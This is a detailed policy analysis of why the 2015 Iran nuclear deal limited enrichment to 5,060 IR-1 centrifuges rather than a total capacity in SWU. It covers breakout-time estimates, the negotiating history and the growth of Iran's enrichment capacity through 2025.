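Three months may be too short to reinstall the IR-2ms. In 2013 Iran took six months to go from 180 of them to the full 1,008, though it may have been waiting for new machines, whereas the stored ones were ready. The exact speed matters little, because the simple formula would give 6.5 months instead of 6.0 if the IR-2ms took six months to install.

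According to Albright and Burkhard, the US Department of Energy's estimate of about a year allowed for reinstalled IR-1s but not IR-2ms. Kuperman was therefore wrong that the administration had ignored all the stored machines, but it had left out the ones that mattered most. Senior American officials, and later French ones, privately told one of the two that the estimate excluded reinstalled IR-2ms, but supporters of the deal did not acknowledge this in public.

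Seven or eight months is the more realistic estimate for a country racing to make a bomb. Iran had never used IR-2ms to produce enriched uranium at the main plant, which gave some reason to doubt that they would work well straight away, but it had run a full cascade of them for several years at the pilot plant. When it began breaching the deal in July 2019, one of its early steps was to reinstall an IR-2m cascade there.

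Negotiators could have asked Iran to disable the stored machines, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) notes that analysts had found no method that would take Iran more than six months to reverse. Destroying only the IR-2ms would have removed most of the difference between a seven-month and a 12-month breakout time, while leaving Iran the IR-1 spares that Nephew wanted it to keep.

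### Installation speed and output per machine

Stored or newly built centrifuges shorten a breakout more when Iran can add more capacity each month. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 article from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, uses a simple model to show how installation speed and output per machine combine.

In the model's first stage, Iran accumulates 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, which takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram. In the second, it enriches this stock further to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which takes another 1,000 SWU. For the 2015 deal, the model starts with the permitted stock and a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. Each month, Iran adds two cascades of 170 IR-1s each, with each machine providing 1 SWU a year. Iran finishes the first stage in the seventh month and the second about two months later. The author then adds time for rearranging the cascades, for a total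 of nearly a year.

The second case uses the pace Iran reached in 2025, about six cascades a month, and machines that produce about 6 SWU each. The first stage then takes just over three months, and the total falls to four or five months.

The article changes the speed and model of the centrifuges at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributes. The table below shows the two effects separately. It also corrects the starting stock, which the article treats as 300 kg of uranium instead of 300 kg of UF6. The breakout times do not include the time needed to rearrange the cascades.

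| Installation speed | 1 SWU per machine | 6 SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Two cascades a month | 9.0 months | 5.8 months |
| Six cascades a month | 7.0 months | 4.0 months |

Tripling the installation speed shortens the breakout time by two months if the new machines are IR-1s, while installing better machines at the original speed shortens it by more than three. With both changes, Iran adds 6,120 SWU per year of capacity each month, compared with 340 in the original case. After one month, the new machines have more capacity than the original 5,000 IR-1s.

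At that pace, limiting the machines already in place achieves much less. The article estimates that even if Iran started with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, its breakout time would be only six or seven months, compared with one year under the 2015 deal with 5,060 machines running. This assumes that Iran has enough advanced centrifuges ready to install. The article acknowledges that nobody outside Iran knows how many it has left, or how many it can still make after the damage to its factories.

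## Why the limit named one model instead of a total capacity

In the summer of 2014, many people following the talks expected a limit on enrichment capacity. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, July 7* predicted that negotiators would set any limit in SWU rather than as a number of centrifuges. It explained that a ceiling of 10,200 SWU a year would let Iran run 10,200 IR-1s or between 2,100 and 3,300 IR-2ms. The IR-2m figure is a range because each machine might do three to five times the work of an IR-1.

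Iran's leaders also used separative work units (SWU) that week. On 7 July, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, complained that the six powers wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU, after starting from 500 and 1,000. He put the country's long-term need at 190,000 SWU. Crisis Group's *Iran and the P5+1* (2014), a briefing on the stalled talks, quotes the speech. The next day Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran defined its needs in SWU rather than by the number of machines.

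The final deal nevertheless limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges of one model. Its text gives no reason for this choice, and the negotiators have explained it only in part. The problems with the alternatives they discussed explain much of the choice.

### The case for a capacity ceiling

Breakout time depends on capacity, so a ceiling in SWU would have fixed the quantity that most concerned the United States. *Crafting a Well-Rounded Nuclear Deal With Iran* (Perkovich, 2014) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) calculated such a ceiling in January 2014 at 3,600 SWU a year, which meant fewer than 4,000 IR-1s or 900 IR-2ms.

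Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, preferred to base the scale of enrichment on the fuel Iran's reactors needed. He thought a programme sized for breakout made sense for a state keeping its weapons options open, and that Iran could show peaceful intentions by sizing its enrichment for energy instead. This would have produced a lower ceiling, because Russia was already supplying fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, and the Arms Control Association estimated that the research reactor at Arak might need no more than 1,000 SWU a year once converted to enriched fuel.

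The six powers argued along similar lines in mid-2014, when they asked Iran to cut its capacity to about 1,500 SWU a year. A senior Iranian official told Crisis Group that the number made no sense, because Iran already had enough enriched uranium to fuel Arak for years and could make a bomb even with 1,500 SWU. That is true, but making a bomb from natural uranium would take more than three years at that capacity, assuming 5,000 SWU per weapon.

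A capacity ceiling would also have let Iran modernise. In *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) proposed a two-stage plan. For five years, Iran would hold its working capacity at about the current level, 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year, while replacing its 10,000 working IR-1s with IR-2ms. Iran had already installed about 1,000 IR-2ms, and Glaser and colleagues thought it would need at most another 1,000 for its research reactors. It could also develop better models and make parts for perhaps 10,000 of them, but would store the parts unassembled under IAEA monitoring. In the second stage, Iran and other countries would try to agree on a multinational plant for the advanced machines.

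The Arms Control Association supported a limit on total capacity. Its director, Daryl Kimball, argued in "A Solution for the Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Puzzle" (*The National Interest*, 2014) that Iranian scientists could switch to more efficient centrifuges as long as total operating capacity stayed below an agreed level.

Glaser and colleagues estimated that Iran would need at least six months to assemble 1,000 of the stored machines and pipe them together, so the parts would do little to speed up a first bomb. This holds at the capacity they proposed, 10,000 SWU a year. A plant of that size starting from natural uranium needs six months to enrich enough for one weapon, so the new machines would be ready only as it finished. But the one-year breakout time Washington wanted requires a plant half that size, which would still have half the work left after six months. Adding 1,000 machines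 of 10 SWU a year each would let it finish in two more months, cutting the breakout time to eight months.

In June 2015, after the parties had announced the limit on IR-1s, Heinonen and Henderson argued in a Washington Institute paper that Iran's installed capacity should not exceed 5,000 SWU a year. They wrote that this calculation "depends on the efficiency of the centrifuges, not just their number". Unlike a count of machines, their ceiling would have covered improvements in the IR-1 itself.

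### Working output and installed capacity

The fullest criticism of a capacity ceiling came from Edelman and Ross, two former American officials who chaired JINSA's task force on Iran. In *Separative Work Units (SWU) and a Final Deal with Iran*, they accepted that SWU measured what Iran was producing and how fast it could break out better than the number of machines did. But they thought a SWU ceiling would do less than a limit on machines to restrict what Iran could produce if it tried. With no other restrictions, Iran could respect the ceiling without removing anything, and might even expand its plants.

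Iran's July 2014 offer shows the problem with limiting total capacity. Its negotiators signalled that they would freeze working capacity at 9,400 SWU a year, perhaps for three to seven years. A senior official described this to Crisis Group as a cut of more than half, since Iran had 22,000 to 24,000 SWU installed. But the idle machines would have stayed in place. If a weapon needs 5,000 SWU, the breakout time from natural uranium would have been 6.4 months at the frozen level but less than three months with every machine running. A former Iranian official said that under the proposal Iran would also keep installing centrifuges without starting them.

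The official's figures also show how estimates of output could change depending on what was being argued. If each of the 1,008 IR-2ms accounted for 5 SWU, the total implies between 0.92 and 1.03 SWU for each of the 18,458 IR-1s. Iran reportedly used 0.66 SWU in the breakout calculations. It benefited from a high figure when it wanted credit for leaving machines idle and from a low one when it was asking to keep more of them.

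According to Albright's (2014) testimony to the US Senate, *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, Iran also suggested running all its centrifuges more slowly and feeding them less uranium, which might have cut output by a third. Western negotiators rejected this because Iran could undo it in a day. Slowing the rotors by only 10 to 18 percent would be enough to cut output by a third, because output rises so steeply with speed. Reducing the feed has a much weaker effect.

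By early 2015, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, American officials had become more open to a limit on total capacity but wanted to enforce it by restricting the supply of UF6 gas. Making one weapon from natural uranium takes roughly nine tonnes of UF6, so a small enough stockpile would interrupt a breakout. The Institute objected that the plan's success would then depend on how quickly Iran could make more gas.

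Edelman and Ross's criticism applies to any limit on running centrifuges, whether it counts machines or SWU. A cap on the number of working IR-1s would also have left thousands of idle ones in the hall. Heinonen and Henderson avoided this by limiting installed capacity, but that requires a figure for how much each installed machine can do. Under their ceiling of 5,000 SWU, Iran could have claimed 7,575 IR-1s using its own figure of 0.66 SWU per machine, while the American range of 0.9 to 1.0 would have allowed between 5,000 and 5,555. Heinonen and Henderson suspected that an IR-1 could do 1.3 SWU, which would have allowed 3,846, about 1,200 fewer than the deal they were criticising allowed.

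### Leaving the machines in place

Khamenei and President Hassan Rouhani had said that Iran would not dismantle a single centrifuge. This made it attractive to leave the machines in place and disconnect the pipes between them, an option American officials reportedly considered in the autumn of 2014. Unconnected centrifuges do almost no useful enrichment, and inspectors can see that pipes are missing. JINSA estimated that a breakout time of six to twelve months would require leaving only 12 to 24 of Iran's 60 working cascades connected.

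The experts JINSA consulted thought Iran could reconnect the pipes within several months at most. Under the interim deal, Iran had removed the links between two pairs of cascades at Fordow in a day or two, but there are far more pipes inside a cascade. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2014), in *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*, had called for limits that would take years to undo.

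Albright also worried about a slower reversal. Iran might reconnect its machines and say it was only retaliating because the United States had not delivered the promised sanctions relief. Without an obvious race for a bomb, other governments would find it hard to justify a strong response.

In February 2015, two diplomats described a variant to the Associated Press, whose story Ynetnews ran as *US, Iran discussing nuclear talks compromise over uranium enrichment*. Iran might keep most of its nearly 10,000 working centrifuges but re-pipe the cascades so that they produced less. It would also ship out most of its product and store only a set amount of gas, depending on how many centrifuges it kept. Restoring the old layout could take months and inspectors would soon notice, but each centrifuge would still be as powerful as before.

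Salehi joined the talks that month. In an August 2015 interview translated by MEMRI, a group that monitors Middle Eastern media, he described how they got past the impasse. He said an American expert rejected the basic assumption behind Iran's calculations but would not reveal the American one. Salehi would not share his calculations either. He then told Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, that he would sign immediately if Moniz could name one place in the world that enriched uranium by the method Washington was demanding. Moniz accepted the point but said Iran's proposal also had practical problems. Salehi withdrew it, and the two men started again and eventually arrived at about 6,000 centrifuges.

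Salehi does not describe the method, but the timing suggests it was the re-piped cascades, which would have been a strange way to run a plant. His account is one-sided, and he gave it to an Iranian newspaper while critics in Iran were attacking the deal. If his account is roughly right, the negotiators settled on a smaller number of ordinary cascades after each side had given up a more complicated scheme.

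### 5,060 machines of any model

A limit on the number of centrifuges, regardless of model, would have been the simplest to check because inspectors would only have had to count casings. Iran could have used whichever model it liked. The table shows what 5,060 machines could do under such a limit. The last column is based on the assumptions that Iran starts with natural uranium and that one weapon requires 5,000 SWU.

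| Model | SWU per machine per year | Capacity of 5,060 machines (SWU/year) | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 | 4,554 | 13.2 |
| IR-2m | 4–5 | 20,240–25,300 | 2.4–3.0 |
| IR-6 | 5.2 (from 2025 production data) | 26,312 | 2.3 |
| IR-8 | 16.2 (Iran's claim, if it refers to UF6) | 81,972 | 0.7 |
| IR-8 | 24 (Iran's claim as stated) | 121,440 | 0.5 |

The IR-8 rows are hypothetical, since that model was still an untried prototype in 2015. But Iran could have used the IR-2m immediately. Replacing 1,008 of its permitted IR-1s with the IR-2ms it had already installed would have raised the plant's capacity from 4,554 to about 8,180 SWU a year. The breakout time would have fallen from 13.2 to 7.3 months with the same number of machines.

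Several proposals tried to fix this by lowering the permitted number of centrifuges if Iran used better machines. Einhorn, who had negotiated with Iran for the United States, suggested in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014) between 2,000 and 6,000 IR-1s, or significantly fewer centrifuges if Iran included IR-2ms. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker proposed 2,000 to 4,000 IR-1s "or an equivalent number of advanced centrifuges". American negotiators apparently still had something similar in mind at the turn of the year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Iran get closer to nuclear deal* (2015), they wanted Iran to keep about 4,500 of its existing machines, or fewer if it replaced them with advanced ones.

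A count adjusted for model needs a conversion rate between models, so it is really a capacity limit expressed in IR-1s. That rate was very uncertain. Albright estimated that 1,000 IR-2ms were equivalent to between 3,000 and 5,000 IR-1s, so a limit of 4,500 IR-1s would have allowed between 900 and 1,500 IR-2ms. Iran had 1,008 IR-2ms. At three to one, it could have run all of them and nearly 1,500 IR-1s as well, but at five to one it could have run at most 900 of them, with no IR-1s.

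Naming one model removed the need for a rate to convert machines into enrichment capacity, and it relied on the IR-1, the only centrifuge with a production record. ISIS had moved towards this option during 2014. Its January proposal set the limit in SWU, and its June paper allowed an equivalent number of advanced machines. The model terms attached to Albright's December testimony allowed only IR-1s, only at Natanz, and suggested that the number could reach 4,000 to 5,000.

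Advanced centrifuges were also a danger outside the declared plant. Albright pointed out that if the IR-8 performed as Iran claimed, 1,125 of them could replace 18,000 IR-1s. A secret plant could then be much smaller, and Iran would need to buy less equipment abroad to build it. A European diplomat told Crisis Group that even small numbers of advanced machines would make a covert breakout quicker.

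Any ceiling that lets a state exchange old machines for new ones has a weakness, because the state can advance its technology without exceeding the limit. If Iran had replaced 5,000 IR-1s with 1,000 IR-2ms, its declared capacity would have stayed about the same, but it would have gained experience running the better model and a legitimate reason to keep making parts for it. Glaser and colleagues wanted the IAEA to track rotors and casings to guard against this. The final deal included rotor tracking and also kept the advanced models out of production.

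### How the number reached 5,060

Most of the figures from the talks come from anonymous officials, and the figures sometimes conflict. The early ones in the table are from Ynetnews, Crisis Group, and *Draft nuclear deal limits Iran's uranium centrifuges to 6,000* (Jahn and Klapper, 2015), an Associated Press report written two weeks before the framework agreement.

| Date | United States or the six powers | Iran |
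|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 500–1,500 machines at first, with 4,000 as a possible compromise | |
| July 2014 | About 1,500 SWU | Freeze at 9,400 SWU |
| November 2014 | Up to 4,500 machines | Little movement |
| Around January 2015 | About 4,500, or fewer advanced machines | About 8,000 |
| Early March 2015 | 6,500 | |
| 19 March 2015 | About 6,000 | |
| 2 April 2015 | 5,060 enriching, 6,104 installed | Agreed |

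The table mixes SWU and centrifuges, but people in the talks often treated one SWU as one machine. Khamenei's 500 and 1,000 SWU match the range that American officials gave in centrifuges. Kimball wrote that Arak would need 1,000 first-generation centrifuges, while his organisation's newsletter had given the figure as 1,000 SWU. As long as everyone meant the IR-1 and rounded its output to one SWU, the number was the same in either unit. The SWU figures discussed in July 2014 may therefore have differed less from a count of machines than they seemed to.

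The last step, from about 6,000 to 5,060, may not have been an Iranian concession. The draft figure is close to the 6,104 machines that the framework let Iran keep installed, including those at Fordow. On 19 March the two sides were still arguing about whether Iran could run hundreds of centrifuges there. Once they agreed that the Fordow machines would not enrich uranium, the number for Natanz alone was 5,060.

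The American number had more than tripled since early 2014, but the goal of a one-year breakout time had not changed. Smaller stocks of enriched uranium explain much of the increase. Albright calculated that without tight limits on stocks, a one-year breakout time would allow only about 2,000 IR-1s. If Iran could recover 50 kg of UF6 enriched to nearly 20 percent, it could have about 4,000 IR-1s with 700 kg of 3.5 percent UF6, or 6,000 IR-1s with 200 kg. The final terms of 5,060 machines and 300 kg fall between these two cases, slightly on the cautious side.

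Albright did not want to take this trade any further, because the centrifuges would keep adding to the stock. A plant with 10,000 IR-1s would make almost 250 kg of low-enriched UF6 a month. Iran could exceed a limit on stocks within weeks by letting the plant run without shipping the material out, and blame a shipping delay. To exceed a limit on centrifuges, it would have to bring more of them into the hall and connect them.

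### What the negotiators said

American officials mostly explained the limit by what it would achieve. In a statement on the framework, Moniz said the breakout time would be at least a year for at least the next ten years, and that experts from the national laboratories had helped to evaluate and develop the technical proposals. He gave the Senate the same figures in July 2015. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, had said in September 2014 that any breakout attempt must be "so visible and time-consuming" that it could not succeed. Reducing the number of installed machines would serve that aim, but so would several of the rejected options.

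Moniz came closer to explaining the choice of model in an article that year, The Forward's *Negotiator Breaks Down Science of Iran Nuclear Deal*. For ten years, he wrote, "only the oldest and least capable centrifuges may operate". American officials had told Jahn and Klapper that March that people were paying too much attention to the number of centrifuges, because the one-year breakout time also depended on restricting the types Iran could use and how far it could enrich. So the United States clearly wanted to exclude the better models, and treated the number and the model as parts of one limit.

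Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told a closed session of parliament in July 2014 that the West was sensitive about the number of centrifuges and wanted to cut it, according to a press report quoted by the blog Uskowi on Iran (2014). He said his own team wanted enough machines to fuel the Bushehr reactor.

Salehi gave another explanation in a January 2019 television interview, which MEMRI translated under the title *Iranian Nuclear Chief Ali Akbar Salehi*. He said the Americans had insisted on IR-1s because they expected them to break so often that Iran would run out within ten years. He said about 40 percent of the machines had once disintegrated, but Iran had reduced the figure to less than 1 percent.

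An expected shortage of IR-1s is probably not why the limit named that model. If 40 percent of 5,060 machines failed every year, the roughly 12,350 in storage would last about six years. At 20 percent a year, they would last twelve. To count on a shortage, the Americans would have had to expect a very high failure rate, and Albright told the Senate in December 2014 that the rate was "relatively well known" because the IAEA had been monitoring replacements. The deal also allowed Iran to make new IR-1s once its spares fell to 500, so a shortage would not have closed the plant.

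Salehi also said in that interview that Iran would have needed about ten years to test its new centrifuges anyway. Mass-producing them too early would have repeated the failures of the first IR-1s. If he believed this in 2015, Iran gave up less by accepting an IR-1 limit than the performance gap between the IR-1 and the newer models suggests, provided it could continue its research.

### What the terms suggest

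None of these statements explains why the parties counted machines instead of setting a capacity. One likely reason is that they could agree on a number of machines without agreeing on how much those machines could enrich. A European diplomat told Crisis Group in July 2014 that the two sides had different figures for the output of an IR-1, and by Salehi's account they still could not compare calculations in early 2015. American officials could tell Congress that the number meant a breakout time of one year, while Iranian officials could privately believe that it would be longer. Under a ceiling in SWU, the parties would have had to agree on the IR-1's output before they knew how many machines Iran could keep.

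The parties settled their disagreement over the IR-1's capacity within six months of signing, when they put it at 1.0 SWU. But by then the deal had fixed the number of machines for ten years, so Iran lost nothing by accepting the higher figure.

Ease of verification was probably another reason. Albright warned that a plant's annual SWU is hard to determine and that the average can change. To enforce an SWU ceiling, inspectors would have needed regular data on feed, product and tails, and Iran could have disputed their results. A machine count gives a whole number that both sides can check on the same day.

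The terms also resemble a bargain that Crisis Group recommended in August 2014, under which Iran would accept fewer centrifuges and the six powers would tolerate more research on better ones. Iran gave up about half of its working centrifuges and kept the right to test four advanced models with uranium. These included the IR-8, although Albright had wanted to restrict research to models no more capable than the IR-2m. It is unknown whether the negotiators took the idea from Crisis Group, but such a bargain is easier to write when the limit on production names a model. Under a cap on total capacity, every research centrifuge would have used up part of Iran's allowance for production.

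### What the choice cost

The limit restricted Iran to a centrifuge that other countries had discarded. According to Glaser and colleagues, the Dutch had used the original design only in a small pilot plant, and Pakistan had abandoned its own version by the mid-1980s.

This hardly mattered for research reactors. Glaser and colleagues estimated that a converted Arak reactor would need 750 to 3,000 SWU a year, depending on its power, which 5,060 IR-1s could supply. But fuelling Bushehr would take about 100,000 SWU a year, more than Iran could have produced with IR-1s even by filling both production halls at Natanz, which had room for 50,000 centrifuges. Salehi gave his estimate of Iran's domestic fuel needs in newer machines, according to Naharnet's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Needs 30,000 New Centrifuges for Fuel*.

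In a radio interview, WFDD's *US Energy Secretary*, Moniz acknowledged that Iran would eventually need more advanced centrifuges for a commercial programme and said the ones it kept were "part of the learning curve". Running IR-1s would teach operators how to manage a plant, but probably little about carbon-fibre rotors. From the American point of view, the IR-1's inefficiency was an advantage because it hindered the production of weapons-grade uranium as well as reactor fuel.

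The other drawback was that the deal had no working rate for exchanging one model for another. Albright had recommended keeping SWU for this purpose even though he opposed it as a limit. The parties planned to compare models by measured output, but only from year 11. Until then, using any advanced machine to accumulate enriched uranium was a violation, but the limit did not measure its size. If Iran had started a cascade of 174 IR-2ms at 4.5 SWU each, it would have had to shut down 870 IR-1s to keep its capacity level, but the ten-year limit did not provide for that calculation.

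## When Iran ran several models at once

The 2015 deal would have let Iran start replacing its IR-1s in January 2026, at the beginning of year 11. The terms for the next three years were in a long-term enrichment plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA and that the parties kept confidential. The Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security, which had also seen the plan, published its provisions two weeks later.

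### The plan for years 11 to 13

Iran would begin with the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s, counted as roughly one SWU a year each, and expand it steadily until January 2029. It would install between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges and phase out the IR-1s. Under a footnote in the plan, the exact number would depend on the output per machine that the IAEA measured. Iran could have 3,500 machines if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each produced 5 SWU or more. Between those values, the number would fall in proportion as output rose.

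| Measured output (SWU/year) | Machines allowed | Total capacity (SWU/year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 4.5 | about 2,780 | 12,500 |
| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

For machines that produced between 3.6 and 5 SWU a year, the rule capped total capacity at about 12,500 SWU a year. Outside that range it limited only the number of machines, so Iran would have gained by building a machine that produced more than 5 SWU. The Institute thought Iran might try this by raising rotor speeds, which the deal did not appear to forbid. The rule also reduced what Iran could gain by understating its output in the IAEA's test, because a result below 3.6 SWU would not have allowed it any more machines than a result of 3.6.

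Iran also planned to test one cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s from the middle of year 12. The Institute estimated that the IR-6s would add 975 SWU a year and the IR-8s 1,092, bringing the total to 14,567. The IR-8 figure was little more than a guess, since no IR-8 had yet enriched any uranium.

In the plan, Iran undertakes to "expand installed enrichment capacity", and the numbers come to about two and a half times the starting level of 5,060 SWU. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, an explainer on breakout calculations, is wrong to state that the limits on advanced machines in these years would ensure that overall capacity "remains the same". To stay at 5,060 SWU, Iran could have installed only about 1,400 machines at 3.6 SWU each, or 1,000 at 5 SWU. The Association describes the deal's limits in the future tense, so it probably wrote the appendix before the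 plan leaked.

The Institute calculated that tripling Iran's capacity would cut the breakout time from 12 months to four by the end of year 13. In 2015, before it had the details, it had estimated six months. Dividing the work by the capacity gives a similar answer of 3.4 months with the permitted 300 kg stock.

In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Olli Heinonen wrote that under the plan the breakout time would shrink to "a few weeks or less". The plan's numbers don't support this, because a three-week breakout would take about 72,000 SWU a year. His estimate fits the plant of 100,000 SWU a year that Iranian officials hoped to build later, which could produce enough uranium for a weapon in about 15 days. Heinonen calculated that such a plant would need 20,000 to 25,000 IR-2ms or 7,000 to 10,000 IR-8s. The Institute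 found no limit in the plan on the number of IR-2m or IR-4 machines after year 13, so the plan would not have prevented Iran from building the plant with IR-2ms from then on.

### Growth after 2019

Iran began to abandon its commitments in May 2019 and moved to advanced centrifuge models years earlier than planned. The deal had allowed it to keep testing the IR-4 and IR-6 with uranium, so it already had designs to build from. By 2020 it was accumulating enriched uranium from advanced models at the Natanz pilot plant, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent there.

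The Institute's analysts estimated Iran's working capacity from each quarterly IAEA report. In September 2022, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) put it at 16,600 SWU a year, up from 12,600 in the previous report. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated about 19,000 in May 2024. Capacity then more than doubled in nine months, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025). The row for early 2022 comes from an inventory in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022), converted at 0.9 SWU per IR-1.

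| Date | Centrifuges enriching uranium | Estimated capacity (SWU/year) |
|---|---|---|
| Under the deal | 5,060 | 4,500–5,060 |
| Early 2022 | 7,622 | 12,400 |
| May 2022 | Not stated | 12,600 |
| September 2022 | Not stated | 16,600 |
| May 2024 | about 10,000 | 19,000 |
| February 2025 | 16,880 | 45,600 |

The published total for February 2025 is 43,768 SWU, but it leaves out one of the four lines in the analysts' table. All four lines add up to 45,593 SWU.

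The number of working machines slightly more than tripled between the deal and February 2025, while capacity rose at least ninefold. Counting only working IR-1s would have missed most of this growth. In early 2022 Iran was running 5,766 IR-1s, with 1,044 at Fordow and about 4,700 at Natanz. The Natanz total was below the 5,060 the deal had allowed, but Iran's total capacity was already about two and a half times what it had been under the deal.

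### From a list of cascades to SWU

The IAEA's reports list how many cascades of each model Iran has planned, installed and put into operation at each plant, but not their capacity in SWU. To estimate that, analysts multiply the number of cascades of each model by the number of machines per cascade and an assumed output per machine, then add up the results.

The IAEA's report of 31 May 2025 contains the last full list before the Israeli and American strikes that June. It covers 125 full cascades, some of them idle, in three plants. The table below applies the method to all 125. Most cascades held about 174 machines, but the newest IR-4 cascades held 166. The table uses outputs per machine that reproduce the February 2025 totals of Albright and colleagues, since the IAEA's report does not give outputs.

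| Model | Cascades | Machines | Share of machines | Assumed output (SWU/year) | Capacity (SWU/year) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 42 | 7,232 | 34% | 0.9 | 6,500 | 10% |
| IR-2m | 40 | 6,960 | 32% | 3.7 | 25,750 | 40% |
| IR-4 | 25 | 4,246 | 20% | 3.7 | 15,700 | 24% |
| IR-6 | 18 | 3,128 | 15% | 5.25 | 16,400 | 26% |
| Total | 125 | 21,566 | | | 64,400 | |

One of the 25 IR-4 cascades also contained four IR-6s, which the table counts under IR-6. Smaller test cascades and single machines bring the total to just over 21,900.

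The IR-1 made up a third of the machines but only a tenth of the capacity, while the IR-6 made up about a seventh of the machines and a quarter of the capacity. The cascades Iran was operating held about 17,650 machines and had a capacity of about 48,800 SWU a year, three-quarters of the total capacity.

In February 2015, before the deal, Iran had 19,466 centrifuges installed, with a capacity of about 20,300 SWU a year at the same assumed outputs. Ten years later, it had only 11 percent more centrifuges but more than three times the capacity. Under a limit on the total number of centrifuges set at the 2015 level, this increase would have counted as a small violation.

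### How reliable the assumed outputs are

The IR-1s' share of capacity changes little with the output assumed for the IR-2m and IR-4. If each IR-2m and IR-4 did 3 SWU a year, the low end of the usual range, total capacity would be about 56,500 SWU and the IR-1s would supply 12 percent. If each did 5 SWU, the total would be about 79,000 SWU and the IR-1s would supply 8 percent. The total is much less certain, because the two estimates differ by more than 22,000 SWU, over four times the plant's entire capacity under the deal.

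Analysts have also raised their estimate of the IR-6's capacity. In September 2022 Albright and colleagues put a cascade of 164 IR-6s at about 600 SWU a year, or 3.7 per machine. By 2025 the figure was 5.25 per machine. Applying the later figure to the IR-6s running in September 2022 would raise the total capacity for that month by about 1,600 SWU a year. A small part of the growth between the two dates is therefore a correction to the IR-6's rating.

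Good evidence supported the correction. In December 2024 Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 20 percent into two linked IR-6 cascades at Fordow to enrich it to 60 percent. Because no other model contributed to these cascades' product, Albright and colleagues could calculate the IR-6's separative work alone. They assumed tails of 4 percent and got about 5 SWU per machine. The IAEA's production figures for spring 2025 give 5.2 under the same assumption.

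This method doesn't work for individual models at the main Natanz plant, where four models were all making uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Before the deal, analysts could divide the plant's work by the number of IR-1s, but now they had one total for four models. An overestimate for the IR-2m and an underestimate for the IR-4 would cancel out in the plant's total.

Production figures still offer a check on the assumed outputs as a set. From 8 February to 16 May 2025, the plant made 2,671 kg of UF6 enriched to no more than 5 percent. If the product averaged 4.5 percent and the tails 0.4 percent, the plant was working at a rate of 29,000 to 36,000 SWU a year. The range is wide because Iran used some feed already enriched to as much as 2 percent. The assumed outputs give the plant a working capacity of 33,400 SWU a year in February and 36,000 in May, so they look about right, or up to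 a fifth too high.

### Why restoring the limit would not have restored the year

In 2021 and 2022 Iran and the other parties negotiated over reviving the deal. On the original terms, Iran would have returned to 5,060 IR-1s and stored its other machines. In February 2022, when American diplomats described the talks as nearly finished, the Biden administration reportedly expected the breakout time under a revived deal to be well short of a year.

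Misztal and Ruhe published an estimate that month for JINSA, which opposed reviving the deal on the same terms. They calculated a breakout time of 6.5 months if Iran stored the advanced machines it was already running, and 4.8 months if it first installed the additional machines it had announced.

| | Machines running in early 2022 | With planned additions |
|---|---|---|
| Stored IR-1s | 1,212 | 2,056 |
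| Stored advanced machines | 1,856 | 2,880 |
| Stored capacity, in IR-1 equivalents | 9,181 | 14,507 |
| Reinstalling machines | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Making 590 kg of 3.67% uranium | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Rearranging cascades | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Enriching to 20%, then 90% | 6.2 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| Total | 26.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |

An IR-1 equivalent is the enrichment capacity of one IR-1 centrifuge. Misztal and Ruhe counted an IR-2m as 4.1 IR-1 equivalents, an IR-4 as 3.7 and an IR-6 as 5.8. They published their two estimates in four-week months, which convert to about 6.0 and 4.4 calendar months.

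The three weeks allowed for reinstallation are unrealistically short. Iran would have had to install some 3,000 machines, or about 18 cascades, but in the three months to late May 2025 it installed only seven full cascades. However, a slower pace doesn't change the result much. If Iran had started with the advanced models and brought back four cascades a month, close to its fastest pace before the deal, the enrichment work would have taken 5.1 months as capacity grew, which is still less than half a year.

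The comparison with the original deal is more misleading because Misztal and Ruhe set their breakout time of 6.5 months against the Obama administration's 12, which left out the 1,008 stored IR-2ms. If those are reinstalled at a similar pace, the simple formula gives 6.0 months for 2015. On equal terms, the machines Iran had added by early 2022 shortened the breakout time by about one month. The rest of the apparent loss came from counting stored machines that the official estimate had left out.

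By 2022, it was much harder to justify ignoring advanced centrifuges. Iran had already used them to enrich uranium, and it would have kept that experience whatever happened to the machines. The fleet also grew during the negotiations. Iran had 1,856 advanced machines enriching uranium in early 2022 and more than 14,000 installed in full cascades by May 2025.

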